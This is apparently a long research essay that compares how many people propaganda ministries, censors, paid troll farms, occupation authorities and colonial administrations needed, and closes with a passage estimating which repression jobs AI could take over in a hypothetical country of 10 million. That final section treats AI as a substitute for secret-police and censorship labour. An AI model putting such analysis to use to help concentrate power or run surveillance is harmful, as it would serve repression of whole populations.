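Nazi Germany's propaganda ministry opened in March 1933 with 350 employees in five departments and grew to 2,000 employees in 17 departments by 1939. Some of the early growth came from taking over other ministries' work. The budget grew faster than the staff, from 14 million Reichsmarks in 1933 to 187 million in 1941, so much of the money presumably went to things other than salaries.

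Most of Germany's propagandists worked outside the propaganda ministry. The Nazi party had its own propaganda office, older than the ministry, which trained speakers and organised rallies. Goebbels ran both, and regional officials often held a post in each, so adding the two staffs together would count some people twice. The national broadcaster answered to the ministry but had several thousand employees of its own. The armed forces' propaganda companies, which sent reporters and cameramen to the front, had about 15,000 people at their peak, by the usual count.

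Artists also had to join a state chamber to work, and the chambers for music, theatre and the visual arts had more than 150,000 members in 1937. Few of them were propagandists in any useful sense, but Goebbels could end their careers.

From July 1933, ministry officials held a daily press conference where they told selected journalists what to report and how. Newspapers with no correspondent in Berlin received the instructions in writing. The ministry issued between 80,000 and 100,000 instructions by 1945, or around 20 a day. Germany still had more than 2,000 newspapers in the late 1930s, so a handful of officials could change what millions of people read the next morning.

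The ministry praised or reprimanded editors after newspaper articles appeared, and did not routinely read the articles beforehand. A law of October 1933 restricted journalism to people on an official register and made editors personally responsible for what they printed. Editors employed by the newspapers therefore did most of the censoring.

Journalists had to destroy the instructions after following them. Some at the *Frankfurter Zeitung* hid their notes instead, and Walter Schwerdtfeger, who passed instructions to the foreign press, stayed in prison until 1945. These courageous acts did not stop the instructions from working.

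The Nazi regime used more people to monitor public opinion than to instruct journalists. The propaganda ministry's regional offices reported on the national mood, as did the SS intelligence service, which used perhaps 30,000 unpaid contributors, 15 times the ministry's staff in 1939.

### Glavlit and the editors who did its work

Glavlit, the Soviet Union's main censorship body, was founded in 1922 and checked material before publication. Its headquarters probably had fewer than 100 people in the mid-1920s. Historians usually cite a figure from its archives of about 5,000 censors across the country by 1940, or roughly one for every 38,000 residents. Many rural censors also had another job.

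Western reference works of the 1980s often gave Glavlit 70,000 censors, 14 times as many. The Soviet Union then had about as many newspapers as in 1940 and roughly twice as many new book titles, so it is unclear what the extra people would have done. The higher figure may include editors with censorship duties, or staff of the separate state committee that ran publishing houses and printing plants. It may also be a bad guess, as Western estimates of the Stasi's staff were. No reliable series covers the years in between.

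A manuscript passed through several hands before it reached a censor. The author knew roughly what was acceptable. An editor cut whatever looked risky, and the chief editor, who owed the job to the party, checked it again. Glavlit's censor then compared the text with a long secret list of forbidden facts and topics. Printers could not start without the censor's stamp, and the censor checked a finished copy before the print run went on sale.

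Nobody can directly measure how far self-censorship replaced censors, because the sentences that writers decided not to write can't be counted. East Germany gives a rough idea. It had no office that read newspapers before they went to press, so a count of its newspaper censors would be zero. Party officials instead briefed the chief editors every week, and the newspapers were at least as obedient as Soviet ones.

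Evidence from the Soviet Union itself in the late 1980s also suggests that who ran the newspapers mattered more than how many censors there were. Glavlit, the censorship agency, still had its staff and approval stamps, and parliament did not abolish censorship until 1990. By then, newspapers had been printing once-unthinkable material for about three years because Mikhail Gorbachev had been appointing bolder editors.

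### Who writes the Chinese government's posts

For years, journalists and academics believed that China paid a large, separate group of commenters to argue with the government's critics online. People called them the "50-cent party" because they were rumoured to earn 50 Chinese cents (about eight US cents) per post. With little evidence, academics put their number at 250,000 to 300,000, and journalists at 500,000 to 2 million.

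*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) draws on leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. An anonymous blogger released two years of the office's emails in December 2014. Officials had written to the office to claim credit for posts they had made. The three political scientists extracted 43,757 posts from 2,341 emails.

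More than 200 government offices had written 99.3% of the posts. The propaganda office wrote about a fifth, and the rest came from bodies such as the commerce bureau, the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. King and colleagues found no sign that anyone received 50 cents or any other extra pay for posting, which was apparently a part-time duty for government employees. The researchers also looked for automated accounts and concluded that people had written every post.

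The posts hardly ever contained arguments. In a random sample of 200, none defended the government against critics or taunted foreign countries. About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs. The posts came in bursts, often around protests or holidays when officials feared unrest. After riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the office circulated an email about them at 5:30 p.m. and by 8:00 p.m. had reported hundreds of new posts on other subjects. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people, since arguing would have kept attention on the original subject.

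To estimate the national total, they scaled up from the leaked posts:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked posts in one year | counted | 30,215 |
| All posts by Zhanggong's offices | 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ 290,000 users | 0.531 |
| Posts in Jiangxi province | 0.531 × 20.05 million users | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million users | 0.7255 |
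| Posts in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million users | 448 million |

The second step makes the total five times larger. The leaked emails revealed 202 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, that officials used almost only for propaganda. King and colleagues found 829 more that had ten or fewer followers and commented on or forwarded the district government's posts. They assumed that the emails had missed a similar share of all posts as of these accounts. But the 202 accounts produced only 1.6% of the leaked posts, so they are a narrow basis for such a large adjustment.

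A survey gives the method some support. The researchers messaged suspected government commenters across China, without saying they were researchers, and asked whether they had experience guiding public opinion. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of commenters known from the leak and 19% of ordinary users.

The calculation is also inconsistent, giving Jiangxi 20.05 million internet users in one step and 14.68 million in the next. Applying Zhanggong's rate of 0.531 directly to the whole country gives about 328 million posts, a quarter fewer than the estimate of 448 million. The published estimate that one in every 178 posts on commercial sites is fake appears to include the 53% of fabricated posts that went to government sites. Without them, the rate is nearer one in 380. "Hundreds of millions of posts a year" is a fair summary, but 448 million is too precise.

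At five minutes each, 448 million posts would take about 37 million hours to write, equal to fewer than 19,000 full-time jobs. If two million full-time commenters had written them, each would have averaged less than one post per working day. The number of officials who sometimes post could still be very large, because China has so many local offices, but nobody has counted them.

Zhanggong might be unusual, and King and colleagues acknowledge that the police or the Communist Youth League may run other operations, whose staff could be argumentative, paid by the post, or both. But the best evidence now suggests that most government commenters are officials who post alongside their regular work, so the state can probably post more without hiring many more people.

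### Two million people who mostly read

The figure of two million comes from an October 2013 article in The Beijing News about "public opinion analysts", who read social media and report on it. Later writers often took it as the number of Chinese censors or commenters instead. Boehler's *Two million 'internet opinion analysts' employed to monitor China's vast online population* says that most of the analysts worked for the government, and that they sent local leaders daily text messages and written reports about complaints and accusations of corruption.

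The BBC's *China employs two million microblog monitors state media say* reported that the monitors, who are opinion analysts, did not have to delete anything. Its first sentence says the government employs all two million, but its next paragraph says businesses employ some of them. Fong (2014) distinguishes the analysts, who use software to collect opinions, from the people who write comments and delete posts. Global Voices, a citizen-journalism network, reported that universities and charities also use opinion analysts.

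The Beijing News's figure of two million would be about one analyst for every 680 people in China. Nobody seems to have published how the newspaper reached the figure, or how many of the two million did the work full-time. The figure probably includes many officials who spent part of the day reading Weibo. It is therefore weak evidence about the number of analysts and no evidence about the number of censors.

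Internet companies in China do most of the deleting, because the government holds them responsible for what their users post. In 2013 Weibo received around 100 million posts a day, and its censorship office in Tianjin reportedly had about 150 people handling posts that software had flagged. ByteDance, which owns several of China's most popular apps, announced in 2018 that it would expand its reviewing staff from 6,000 to 10,000. These people do the work that Glavlit's censors did, but they are not on the government payroll.

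### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company in St Petersburg that employed people to post under false names. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, financed it. It had to hire writers because, unlike a Chinese propaganda office, it could not tell other offices to write its posts.

Counts of the St. Petersburg troll factory's staff range from about 250 to 800. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia’s Troll Army Hit America* used hacked emails to put the number at more than 600 in 2014. Global Voices (2015) reported more than 400. The journalist Adrian Chen found 400, working 12-hour shifts, according to Wallace House, a journalism centre at the University of Michigan. A former employee told RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that there were about 40 rooms with around 20 people in each, which would make 800 if every room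 was full. In 2017 the Russian magazine RBC reported at least 250, according to Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory’s U.S. operations* (2017).

All of these figures could be roughly right for different dates or different parts of the business. Prigozhin's managers spread the work across several companies. *Russia’s Infamous ‘Troll Factory’ Is Now Posing as a Media Empire* (Kovalev, 2017) describes the group of news sites, with its own reporters, that they had built by 2017. Counting those reporters as agency staff could easily add a hundred or more to the total.

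The number of employees working on the United States is more certain. The US Department of Justice's 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, puts it at more than 80 by July 2016, and RBC's sources put the peak at up to 90. The indictment also lists departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, computing and finance. No court tested these allegations at a full trial, but they agree well with the leaks and the Russian reporting.

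Project Lakhta, Prigozhin's wider operation, had a monthly budget of $1.25 million in September 2016. Journalists have often quoted that figure as the monthly cost of interfering in the American election, but it also covered work targeting Russians, Ukrainians and people in the European Union. In an affidavit in *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova*, the FBI agent David Holt (2018) put the project's actual spending at about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017.

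The American part cost far less. RBC estimated that it took about $2.3 million over the election cycle, including the salaries of 90 people, according to Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked “Troll Factory”* (2017). If the cycle lasted two years, that was about a tenth of the whole project's spending. Writers earned around $1,000 a month and managers about $2,100, as Nextgov's *Russia’s Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017) reported. The agency also paid about 100 Americans to help stage some 40 rallies. They did not know whom they were working for, so they had no real opportunity to refuse.

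Leaked documents show that on 28 February 2015, the day after gunmen killed the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov, managers told writers to suggest that Ukrainians might be involved and that the murder was a provocation. The same day "Natalya Drozdova", an invented blogger who usually wrote about art and everyday life, wrote that Nemtsov's own side had sacrificed him. Managers counted only posts that included set keywords and a picture or video, and that ran to at least 700 characters on the day shift or 1,000 at night.

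### Output per person

The available figures measure different kinds of work, so they allow only loose comparisons.

| Work | Basis | Output per person or office |
|---|---|---|
| Checking Soviet publications, 1940 | about 5,000 censors; over 7,000 newspapers and about 40,000 books | 1.4 newspapers, plus 8 books a year |
| Posting by Zhanggong's offices, 2013 | 30,215 leaked posts; more than 200 offices | up to 150 posts per office a year |
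| Commenting on American sites, 2014 | Internet Research Agency's targets | over 100 items a day |
| Facebook and Instagram posts for Americans | 177,500 posts; 80 people for an assumed 2.5 years | 3 or 4 posts per working day |

The target of over 100 items comes from BuzzFeed's documents and applies only if one person did everything on the list: 50 comments on news articles, 50 tweets and several Facebook posts. Few people can write 100 thoughtful messages in a day, and most of the resulting comments were in barely coherent English. The much lower rate on Facebook and Instagram understates how hard the staff worked, because it leaves out the time the same people spent on Twitter, making images and running pages.

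The agency's Instagram posts drew more reactions than its tweets, although it tweeted far more often. BuzzFeed News' *Russia’s “Propaganda War” On US Social Media Is Ongoing, New Reports Say* reports that the agency's accounts produced 10.4 million tweets, 116,000 Instagram posts and 61,500 Facebook posts, according to data the platforms gave the US Senate. Tweets made up 98% of these items but attracted 22% of the likes, shares and other reactions, while Instagram posts made up 1% and attracted 55%.

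### When a small central staff is enough

A small propaganda office can control a large press if it can dismiss editors, close newspapers and decide who may work as a journalist. Goebbels had these powers in Germany but not in Italy, an ally with its own government. Because Germany could not give orders to the Italian press, it had to write news stories itself, and its diplomats sent large quantities of them to the Italian propaganda ministry. Italian newspapers often used these stories because they were more detailed than their own correspondents' reports.

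The Internet Research Agency was in the same position in America. It had to pay for every post, and it depended on companies that could shut it out, a power no German newspaper had over Goebbels. In August and September 2017, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter suspended 118 of its accounts and communities, which according to Meduza could reach 6 million subscribers.

The ministry's 2,000 employees are a poor measure of how many people Nazi propaganda depended on, because many times more journalists, broadcasters and printers carried out the ministry's instructions. Media workers could occasionally do serious damage by refusing to cooperate, as Soviet state media staff did in August 1991 when they broadcast Yeltsin's speeches. But they mostly obeyed, and a journalist who resigned was easy to replace.

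### Output and persuasion

The agency's Facebook posts reached 126 million people, according to New Knowledge, a company that analysed the data for the Senate. "Reached" may mean only that a post appeared on someone's screen. The political scientist Gregory Eady and colleagues later compared American Twitter users' exposure to Russian accounts with their survey answers from the 2016 campaign. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They did not study Facebook or Instagram, where people responded to the agency's posts much more than on Twitter.

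In 2014, the agency's own staff warned in a report that American readers reacted "extremely negatively" to pro-Russian comments and assumed that the writers were ideologues or paid. Anton Nossik, an expert on the Russian internet, thought paid comments in Russia also had little effect because they were easy to spot.

Control of the media makes persuasion easier but does not guarantee it. Economists led by Maja Adena found that radio increased support for the Nazi party once the party controlled the airwaves. But antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism already had a long history, and they seem to have backfired in places without that history.

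China's government may not need to persuade anyone, because people who dislike it cannot join a protest they never hear about. King and colleagues argue that its censors allow a good deal of criticism of officials and concentrate on removing posts that could lead to protests. They could not measure whether the government's cheerleading posts distract people from news of protests, so the effect of several hundred million such posts a year remains unknown.

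## Foreign occupation and colonial administration

In 1941 Germany supervised Denmark with 89 officials, or one for every 43,000 residents. That was slightly fewer per resident than Goebbels's ministry had in Germany, even though the 89 oversaw a whole government and not just the press. So few were enough because Danish ministers, civil servants and police kept working.

Indirect rule means governing a territory through its existing officials and police, supervised by a few outsiders. Colonial powers relied on it long before the Second World War. Its staff ratios are famous because they make it seem that very few people can rule a foreign country, but they usually include only the outsiders.

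### How a few outsiders supervise a state

German planners used the term *Aufsichtsverwaltung*, or supervisory administration. Mazur's *Organisationsstrukturen der deutschen Besatzungsverwaltungen in Frankreich, Belgien und den Niederlanden* (1997) defines it as an arrangement in which the occupier leaves the local administration largely unchanged, monitors it and normally intervenes only in an emergency. Germany had little choice in western Europe because it lacked the staff and money to run the occupied countries directly, according to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from a network of Holocaust archives.

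After the First World War, Allied troops in the Rhineland supervised local authorities, which continued to run the region, as EHNE's *Occupation regimes and logic* describes.

In Belgium, for example, the senior civil servants who headed the ministries, called secretaries-general, took over much of the ministers' power to make rules when the ministers fled in May 1940. The German military administration set up departments in Brussels to deal with the ministries, and regional and district offices to deal with the provinces and towns. When it wanted a new regulation, it usually pressed the secretaries-general to issue one, and Belgian officials and police then applied it. The Germans could also issue decrees themselves, but people were more likely to obey regulations signed by Belgians. If people disobeyed, the Germans could use their military police, military courts and army.

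The Germans also got rid of unwelcome officials by dismissing everyone above a certain age, and by the end of the occupation only three of the 11 secretaries-general had served from the start. But they tried not to make demands that would cause all the secretaries-general to resign. When a Belgian court ruled in 1942 that the secretaries-general had no right to make laws, the Germans agreed to a compromise under which future decrees needed the secretaries-general's unanimous consent.

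Mazur explains this caution with an argument from the Dutch sociologist Cornelis Lammers. Supervisors get most of their information from the local officials they supervise, who can delay, mislead them or keep quiet if pushed too hard. The supervisors' own superiors also blame them for any trouble. Supervisors therefore have reasons to bargain with the local officials and sometimes to speak up for them. Keeping the staff small saves money but gives the occupier less control.

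In *Collaboreren op niveau*, Lammers compares occupations by the level at which local leaders worked with the occupier. In Denmark the government itself did so, while in Belgium and the Netherlands the top civil servants did.

### Werner Best's survey

The best-known figures come from Werner Best, a lawyer and former Gestapo official who helped run the German administration in Paris. In 1941 he toured occupied countries and compared the number of German administrators in each. Later writers mostly know his results through Ulrich Herbert's biography of Best and Mark Mazower's *Hitler's Empire*.

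The table gives the ratios historians usually quote from Best. "Implied" marks a number of officials calculated by dividing the population by his ratio. The figures for local staff are conventional and approximate. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Territory | Population | German officials | Residents per German official | Local officials and police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.8 million | 89 | 43,000 | government in office; about 10,000 police |
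| France, occupied zone | 23 million | 1,500 (implied) | 15,000 | ministries in place; about 100,000 police in the whole country |
| Netherlands | 8.9 million | 1,596 | 5,500 | secretaries-general; more than 200,000 public employees |
| Norway | 2.9 million | 780 (implied) | 3,700 | ministries and police in place |
| Bohemia and Moravia | 7.4 million | 9,400 (implied) | 790 | Czech government; about 350,000 officials |
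| Belgium | 8.3 million | – | – | secretaries-general; ministries and police in place |

The Dutch figure is the easiest to check. Mazur gives 1,596 German officials in the Netherlands in 1941, or one for every 5,600 residents, which is close to Best's ratio. A year later there were 2,000. The Norwegian figure is less certain. Charlton (2025) writes in an unsourced blog comment that administering Norway required 3,000 Germans, nearly four times as many as Best's ratio implies. That figure may include police.

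Best had an interest in low numbers because they supported his view that Germany should dominate Europe by supervising other governments with few German staff. His ratios count only administrators, so they leave out German soldiers and most German police.

Even so, the comparison is informative because the occupier was the same in each country. Denmark had 54 times as many residents per German official as Bohemia and Moravia, and differences in the officials' efficiency can hardly explain so large a gap. The differences between countries came mostly from what Germany wanted and what local leaders were prepared to do.

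In Denmark, Germany wanted quiet, food and military bases, and the Danish government stayed in office to negotiate. A prosecutor at Nuremberg explained that Germany had no formal occupation authority there and worked largely through its diplomatic mission, according to a transcript published by Harvard Law School. In the Netherlands, Germany also hoped to turn the population into Nazis and eventually absorb the country, so it needed more officials. It had already annexed Bohemia and Moravia.

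Germany initially failed to find suitable partners in occupied Norway. Kwiet (1968) describes in *Reichskommissariat Niederlande* how the Norwegian fascist Vidkun Quisling declared himself head of government on the day of the invasion, with Hitler's approval. Almost all Norwegians rejected him, and he had to resign within a week. Hitler then sent a German commissioner, Josef Terboven, to govern with the help of a Norwegian administrative council.

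The ratio of occupation staff to residents could also change without much change in how a country was governed. When the Germans reorganised their offices in Bohemia and Moravia in 1942, some of their staff moved into posts inside the Czech administration, where they could give orders directly. Historians usually put the staff remaining in the German offices at about 1,900, or one for every 3,900 residents, which was a fifth as many per resident as before.

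### Were there really only 7,500 Germans in France?

In *Postwar*, the historian Tony Judt wrote that Germany ran occupied France with 1,500 administrators and 6,000 police. Writers often compare these 7,500 people with France's whole population of about 40 million, which gives one German for every 5,300 residents.

The number of administrators is plausible because it matches what Best's ratio implies. But Best was describing the occupied zone in 1941, where only 23 million people lived. If the 6,000 police were also in that zone, the ratio was one German for every 3,100 residents. The 40 million figure is right only after November 1942, when German troops moved into the south, and by then the number of German staff had also changed.

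Judt's figure of 7,500 also excludes the army. Germany had roughly 100,000 to a million soldiers in France at different times. Most were there to fight the Allies or recover from fighting the Soviet Union, but any French official who thought of disobeying knew they were nearby. The distinction between soldiers and administrators was also unclear, because the military commander's administrative staff consisted largely of civilian officials in uniform, according to INHA, France's national institute for art history.

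The largest omission is the French, who had about 100,000 police, or roughly 17 for every German policeman in Judt's count. Adding them to the 7,500 Germans gives one person for every 370 residents of the whole country, not counting French civil servants. The armistice required the French government to tell its officials in the occupied zone to follow German orders.

Germany may eventually have had too few supervisors in France. According to Mazur, the army cut its district commands there from 142 to 86 in 1942 and gave them up the next year, partly replacing them with small outposts. French officials then found it easier to depart from their instructions, so the low number of Germans late in the occupation was partly a sign of weaker control.

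### Poland and Ukraine

In the east, Germany did not want a functioning local state, whose ministers might have bargained over German plans. Kwiet contrasts the western occupations with those in Poland and the Soviet Union, where the Germans set out to destroy the national elites, murder the Jews and settle German colonists.

In central Poland, the Germans abolished the national government and took over the upper levels of administration. They kept mayors, village heads and a Polish police force of 10,000 to 20,000, all of whom worked under threat of severe punishment. In the occupied Soviet territories, the usual estimates are that the local auxiliary police grew from about 33,000 at the end of 1941 to about 300,000 a year later. So even an occupation that relied on terror needed many local people. It lacked an established administration that could get the population to comply without constant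 force.

Many Ukrainians welcomed the German army in 1941 because they hated Soviet rule. In his London Review of Books review of Mazower's *Hitler's Empire*, the historian Richard Evans describes how Hitler and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, rejected proposals to win Ukrainians over. By February 1944 a German official was complaining that the occupiers had driven a friendly people "into the woods and swamps, as partisans". Germany then had to fight these partisans with soldiers and police it badly needed at the front.

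### British India

Hitler thought he was copying British rule in India. Evans quotes him as saying that the British governed 400 million Indians with 250,000 men, including 50,000 soldiers, and that Germany would rule Russia "with a handful of men". Hitler attributed Britain's success to racial superiority and did not ask how the system worked.

His figure for soldiers was roughly right if he meant British troops, but the other 200,000 men cannot all have been British, because fewer than 200,000 Europeans lived in India, including women and children. He may have been counting the Indian police without realising it.

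A more common figure is the size of the Indian Civil Service, the corps that ran the districts and filled the senior government posts. In 1939 it had about 1,300 members for around 380 million people, or one for every 290,000. But more than 500 of the members were Indians, and about a quarter of the population lived in states that Indian princes governed under British supervision.

The civil service was also only the top of a much larger organisation. India had about 200,000 police, nearly all of them Indian, and an army of roughly 200,000 Indian and 50,000 British soldiers. Together that was about one policeman or soldier for every 840 residents. District officers, who might each be responsible for a million people, also relied on several hundred thousand clerks, village accountants, headmen and watchmen to collect the taxes and keep the records.

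Britain discovered how much it depended on Indian soldiers in 1857, when most of its Bengal army mutinied. Before the revolt, it had about five Indian soldiers for every British one. Afterwards it cut the Indian army and sent more British troops, until the ratio was about two to one. It also kept most of the artillery in British hands. These changes made another mutiny less dangerous, but they were expensive and required troops that Britain could have sent elsewhere.

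### British Africa

Britain had about 1,200 administrators in Africa in the late 1930s for some 43 million people, or one for every 36,000, according to the historian Anthony Kirk-Greene, who called them "the thin white line". Nigeria had 386 for about 20 million, or one for every 52,000. France, which claimed to govern its African colonies more directly, had about twice as many administrators per resident in West Africa as Britain had in Nigeria.

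In northern Nigeria, British officers ruled through Muslim emirs who already had courts, tax collectors and armed followers. The emirs kept part of the taxes to pay their own staffs. British officers advised the emirs and could depose them, and the colony kept African soldiers under British commanders in case of a revolt. Chiefs, court clerks, messengers and interpreters did most of the daily work, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

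Nigeria's ratio was close to Denmark's in 1941, but Denmark had schools, pensions, food rationing and a modern police force. The colonial government in Nigeria provided few services to most people, and in many villages it did little more than collect taxes and settle disputes. A low ratio may simply mean that the rulers are not trying to do much.

Indirect rule also worked badly where there was nobody suitable to rule through. Many communities in south-eastern Nigeria had no chiefs, so the British appointed some. In 1929 rumours of a tax on women set off protests in which thousands of women attacked the new chiefs' courts. Police and soldiers killed more than 50 of them. The government later replaced many of the appointed chiefs with councils that were closer to local custom.

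### The American occupations of Germany and Iraq

The United States occupied southern Germany in 1945 with a very large army, but only about 12,000 people worked for its military government at the end of that year. The American zone had about 17 million people, so this was one staff member for every 1,400 residents. The staff then shrank quickly as German officials took over.

American planners prepared for both willing and unwilling local officials. The contents list of OPNAV's *Civil Affairs Studies* (1944), a US Navy guide to military government, includes sections on using the local police, keeping order without them and checking local staff. In Germany the Americans dismissed well over 100,000 people because of their Nazi connections, which left some offices short of experienced workers. In 1946 they handed most of the vetting to German tribunals, and many of the dismissed officials eventually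 returned.

There was almost no armed resistance. Germany had lost completely, and most Germans wanted food, order and protection from the Soviet Union. These conditions probably mattered more than the quality of the American administrators.

In Iraq in 2003, the American-led Coalition Provisional Authority had between 1,000 and 3,000 staff, depending on the date and on whether contractors are included. Iraq had about 25 million people, or 8,000 to 25,000 for each staff member. The authority had far fewer staff per resident than the American government in Germany, but it was short of Iraqi officials and police to supervise. Looters had wrecked most of the ministries in Baghdad, and many police had gone home.

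In May 2003 the authority banned senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public jobs and dissolved the army of nearly 400,000. Critics argue that this removed the people who could have run the country and gave many armed men a reason to fight. Defenders reply that the army had already disintegrated, and that recalling its mostly Sunni officers would have alarmed the Shia majority and the Kurds. Both may be right, since the soldiers had left their barracks before the order but had little reason to return after it.

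### Twenty security personnel per thousand residents

Supervisors need soldiers or police to enforce their orders if local people refuse to obey. The most influential estimate of how many they need comes from Quinlivan, the RAND analyst who also studied coup-proofing. His *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) compared the number of soldiers and police with the population they had to control. Peaceful places needed only a few per thousand residents, about as many as an ordinary police force. The American constabulary in Germany, for example, had 2.2 per thousand. The hardest cases needed about 20 per thousand.

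The formula is simple:

security personnel = population × 20 ÷ 1,000

Under the rule of 20 troops per thousand people, Iraq's population of 25 million would have required 500,000 troops. The coalition had about 150,000 there after the invasion, or six per thousand. Many people saw the violence that followed as confirmation of the rule, and in 2006 a US Army manual described 20 per thousand as a commonly accepted minimum.

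The evidence for that number was thin. It came mainly from two British campaigns, one against communist guerrillas in Malaya after 1948 and one in Northern Ireland from 1969. Both forces included many local people. Malays made up much of the police in Malaya, and Northern Ireland had its own police and locally recruited soldiers. An occupying force of 20 foreign soldiers for every thousand residents would therefore usually know less about the population than the British-led forces did, and might not speak its language.

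Later research has given the rule little support. Jeffrey Friedman (2011), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, examined 171 campaigns and found that larger forces did somewhat better, but found no threshold at 20 per thousand inhabitants. A study of about 40 cases for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, found a clearer link between success and the number of troops in the area of fighting, with the chance of success rising gradually.

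Governments tend to send more troops to more difficult wars, so these studies can make large forces look less useful than they are. Researchers also have to decide whether to count local police and militias, and a national average can hide a violent province with far too few troops.

Iraq suggests that the effect of troop numbers depends on local support. In 2007 the United States sent about 30,000 extra troops, and over the same period tens of thousands of Sunni fighters switched to the American side. Violence fell sharply. *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) concluded that neither change would have been enough alone. By 2008 the total force was well above 20 per thousand residents, but most of its members were Iraqi soldiers and police, who numbered more than half a million.

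An occupier may keep a large garrison to defend against invasion, not because the population is hard to control. Late in World War II, Germany had more than 300,000 troops in Norway, over 100 for every thousand residents. Hitler kept most of them there because he feared an Allied invasion.

### What happened when local officials refused

Indirect rule saves labour because a few officials who can read a ministry's files and question its head need not repeat its work. Germany kept Denmark quiet with 89 officials in this way, although most of the apparent saving was work that Danes did. Replacing the Danish police alone would have required about 10,000 more people, over 100 times Germany's administrative staff there.

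Denmark's cooperation began to break down in the summer of 1943. Strikes and sabotage spread, and on 28 August the government refused a German demand to declare a state of emergency. The German military commander declared one himself, deposed the government and disarmed the Danish army, according to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme, an educational project at a former concentration camp. The relationship had already been difficult. *Wie die Made im Speck?*, a study of the police in the port of Esbjerg, reports that rival German authorities each seemed to make their own rules for working with the Danes.

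Even then, only part of the state stopped cooperating. Østergård, in *Swords, Shields or Collaborators?*, notes that the ministers withdrew and parliament stopped functioning, but the permanent secretaries went on administering the country. After the war, some historians called these officials a shield for the population. Others, such as Hans Kirchhoff, argued that they had also made the occupation easier for Germany. The two views are compatible, since keeping the food supply and courts running helped both the population and the occupiers.

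The Germans could not round up Denmark's Jews effectively without Danish help. They tried in October 1943, using police they had brought in for the purpose, but caught fewer than 500 people. More than 7,000 escaped to Sweden with the help of Danish neighbours, doctors and fishermen. German officials also contributed to this failure. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Best himself told a German attaché about the operation, and the attaché and other German officials warned the Danes.

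In France the deportations depended even more directly on local police. *Macht und Moral* (Seibel 2010) points out that in the summer of 1942 Germany had neither troops nor police in the unoccupied zone, so it could not arrest Jews there. The French government in Vichy had them arrested and handed them over. On 23 August the archbishop of Toulouse had a protest read out in his churches, and other bishops followed. From September, Vichy refused to carry out the remaining deportations as agreed, and the SS could not force it to.

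About 75,000 Jews were deported from France, and nearly all of them died, but around three-quarters of the country's 320,000 registered Jews survived. Seibel thinks the bishops changed the government's calculations because the government needed the Church's support. He and his colleague Insa Meinen did not always agree on how much the Church mattered compared with military and geopolitical factors, and he writes that it mattered more than he had originally wanted to see. The French officials who had made the arrests possible were also able to slow them down.

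About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were killed. Hollander argues that deportations were more complete where Germany ruled directly, as in the Netherlands, than where it had to pressure a national government, as in Denmark and Vichy France. German rule in the Netherlands was not entirely direct, because Dutch officials kept the population registers and Dutch police made many of the arrests. But no Dutch government remained in the country to refuse on behalf of all of them, so an official who objected had to do so alone, and the Germans could replace him.

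Denmark's police kept working for a year after its government fell. In May 1944 Best demanded that they guard factories and other sites against sabotage, and they refused. On 19 September the Germans raided police stations across the country and deported about 2,000 officers to concentration camps, while most of the others went into hiding. Denmark had no regular police for the next eight months. Crime rose, and the Germans had to rely on their own forces and a few hundred Danish auxiliaries. The Germans still held the country until the surrender in May 1945, and Danish farmers kept selling them food.

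## Which of these jobs AI could take over

Germany supervised 3.8 million Danes in 1941, while the KGB watched 280 million Soviet residents, so their staff sizes are hard to compare directly. The table below applies the earlier ratios to a hypothetical country of 10 million people.

### The figures on one scale

| Body or force | Residents per person | People in a country of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
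| Stasi staff, 1989 | 182 | 55,000 |
| Stasi informers, 1988 | 96 | 104,000 |
| KGB domestic staff, about 1990 | 1,400 | 7,100 |
| Polish domestic staff, 1989 | 1,650 | 6,100 |
| Gestapo, 1937 | 9,700 | 1,000 |
| Gestapo, 1944, including staff abroad | about 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Goebbels's ministry, 1939 | 40,000 | 250 |
| German administrators and police in France | 5,300 | 1,900 |
| The same, plus French police | 370 | 27,000 |
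| Quinlivan's figure for the hardest cases | 50 | 200,000 |
| Soldiers in small successful coups | does not scale | 60 to 500 |

The figure of 4,000 for the Gestapo in 1944 is too high because of the staff abroad. The figure of 1,900 for France would be more than 3,000 if all the Germans worked in the occupied zone.

Only the Stasi's staff and its informers can sensibly be added together, because they worked together. They totaled 159,000 people. The other rows overlap or are alternatives. Some of the Stasi's 55,000 were soldiers and guards, who would also count towards the 200,000 security personnel. A ruler would build something like the Stasi or the Gestapo, but not both. Germany needed so few people in France only because French police did most of the work. The soldiers in a coup are needed for a night or two, while the others work for years.

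The number of secret police in this imagined country ranges from 1,000 to 55,000, so any estimate of how many AI would replace depends heavily on which regime it starts from.

### Desk work

Reading, filing, translating, writing and planning are desk work, and guarding, patrolling and arresting are physical work. Acquiescence is not labour at all. A rough sorting of the Stasi's staff gives these numbers:

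| Kind of work | Stasi jobs | Share of staff | People in a country of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly desk | management, typing | 15.6% | 8,600 |
| Mostly physical | guards, passport control and searches, military operations | 32.6% | 17,900 |
| Mixed | case officers, technicians, supplies, medical and other staff | 51.8% | 28,500 |

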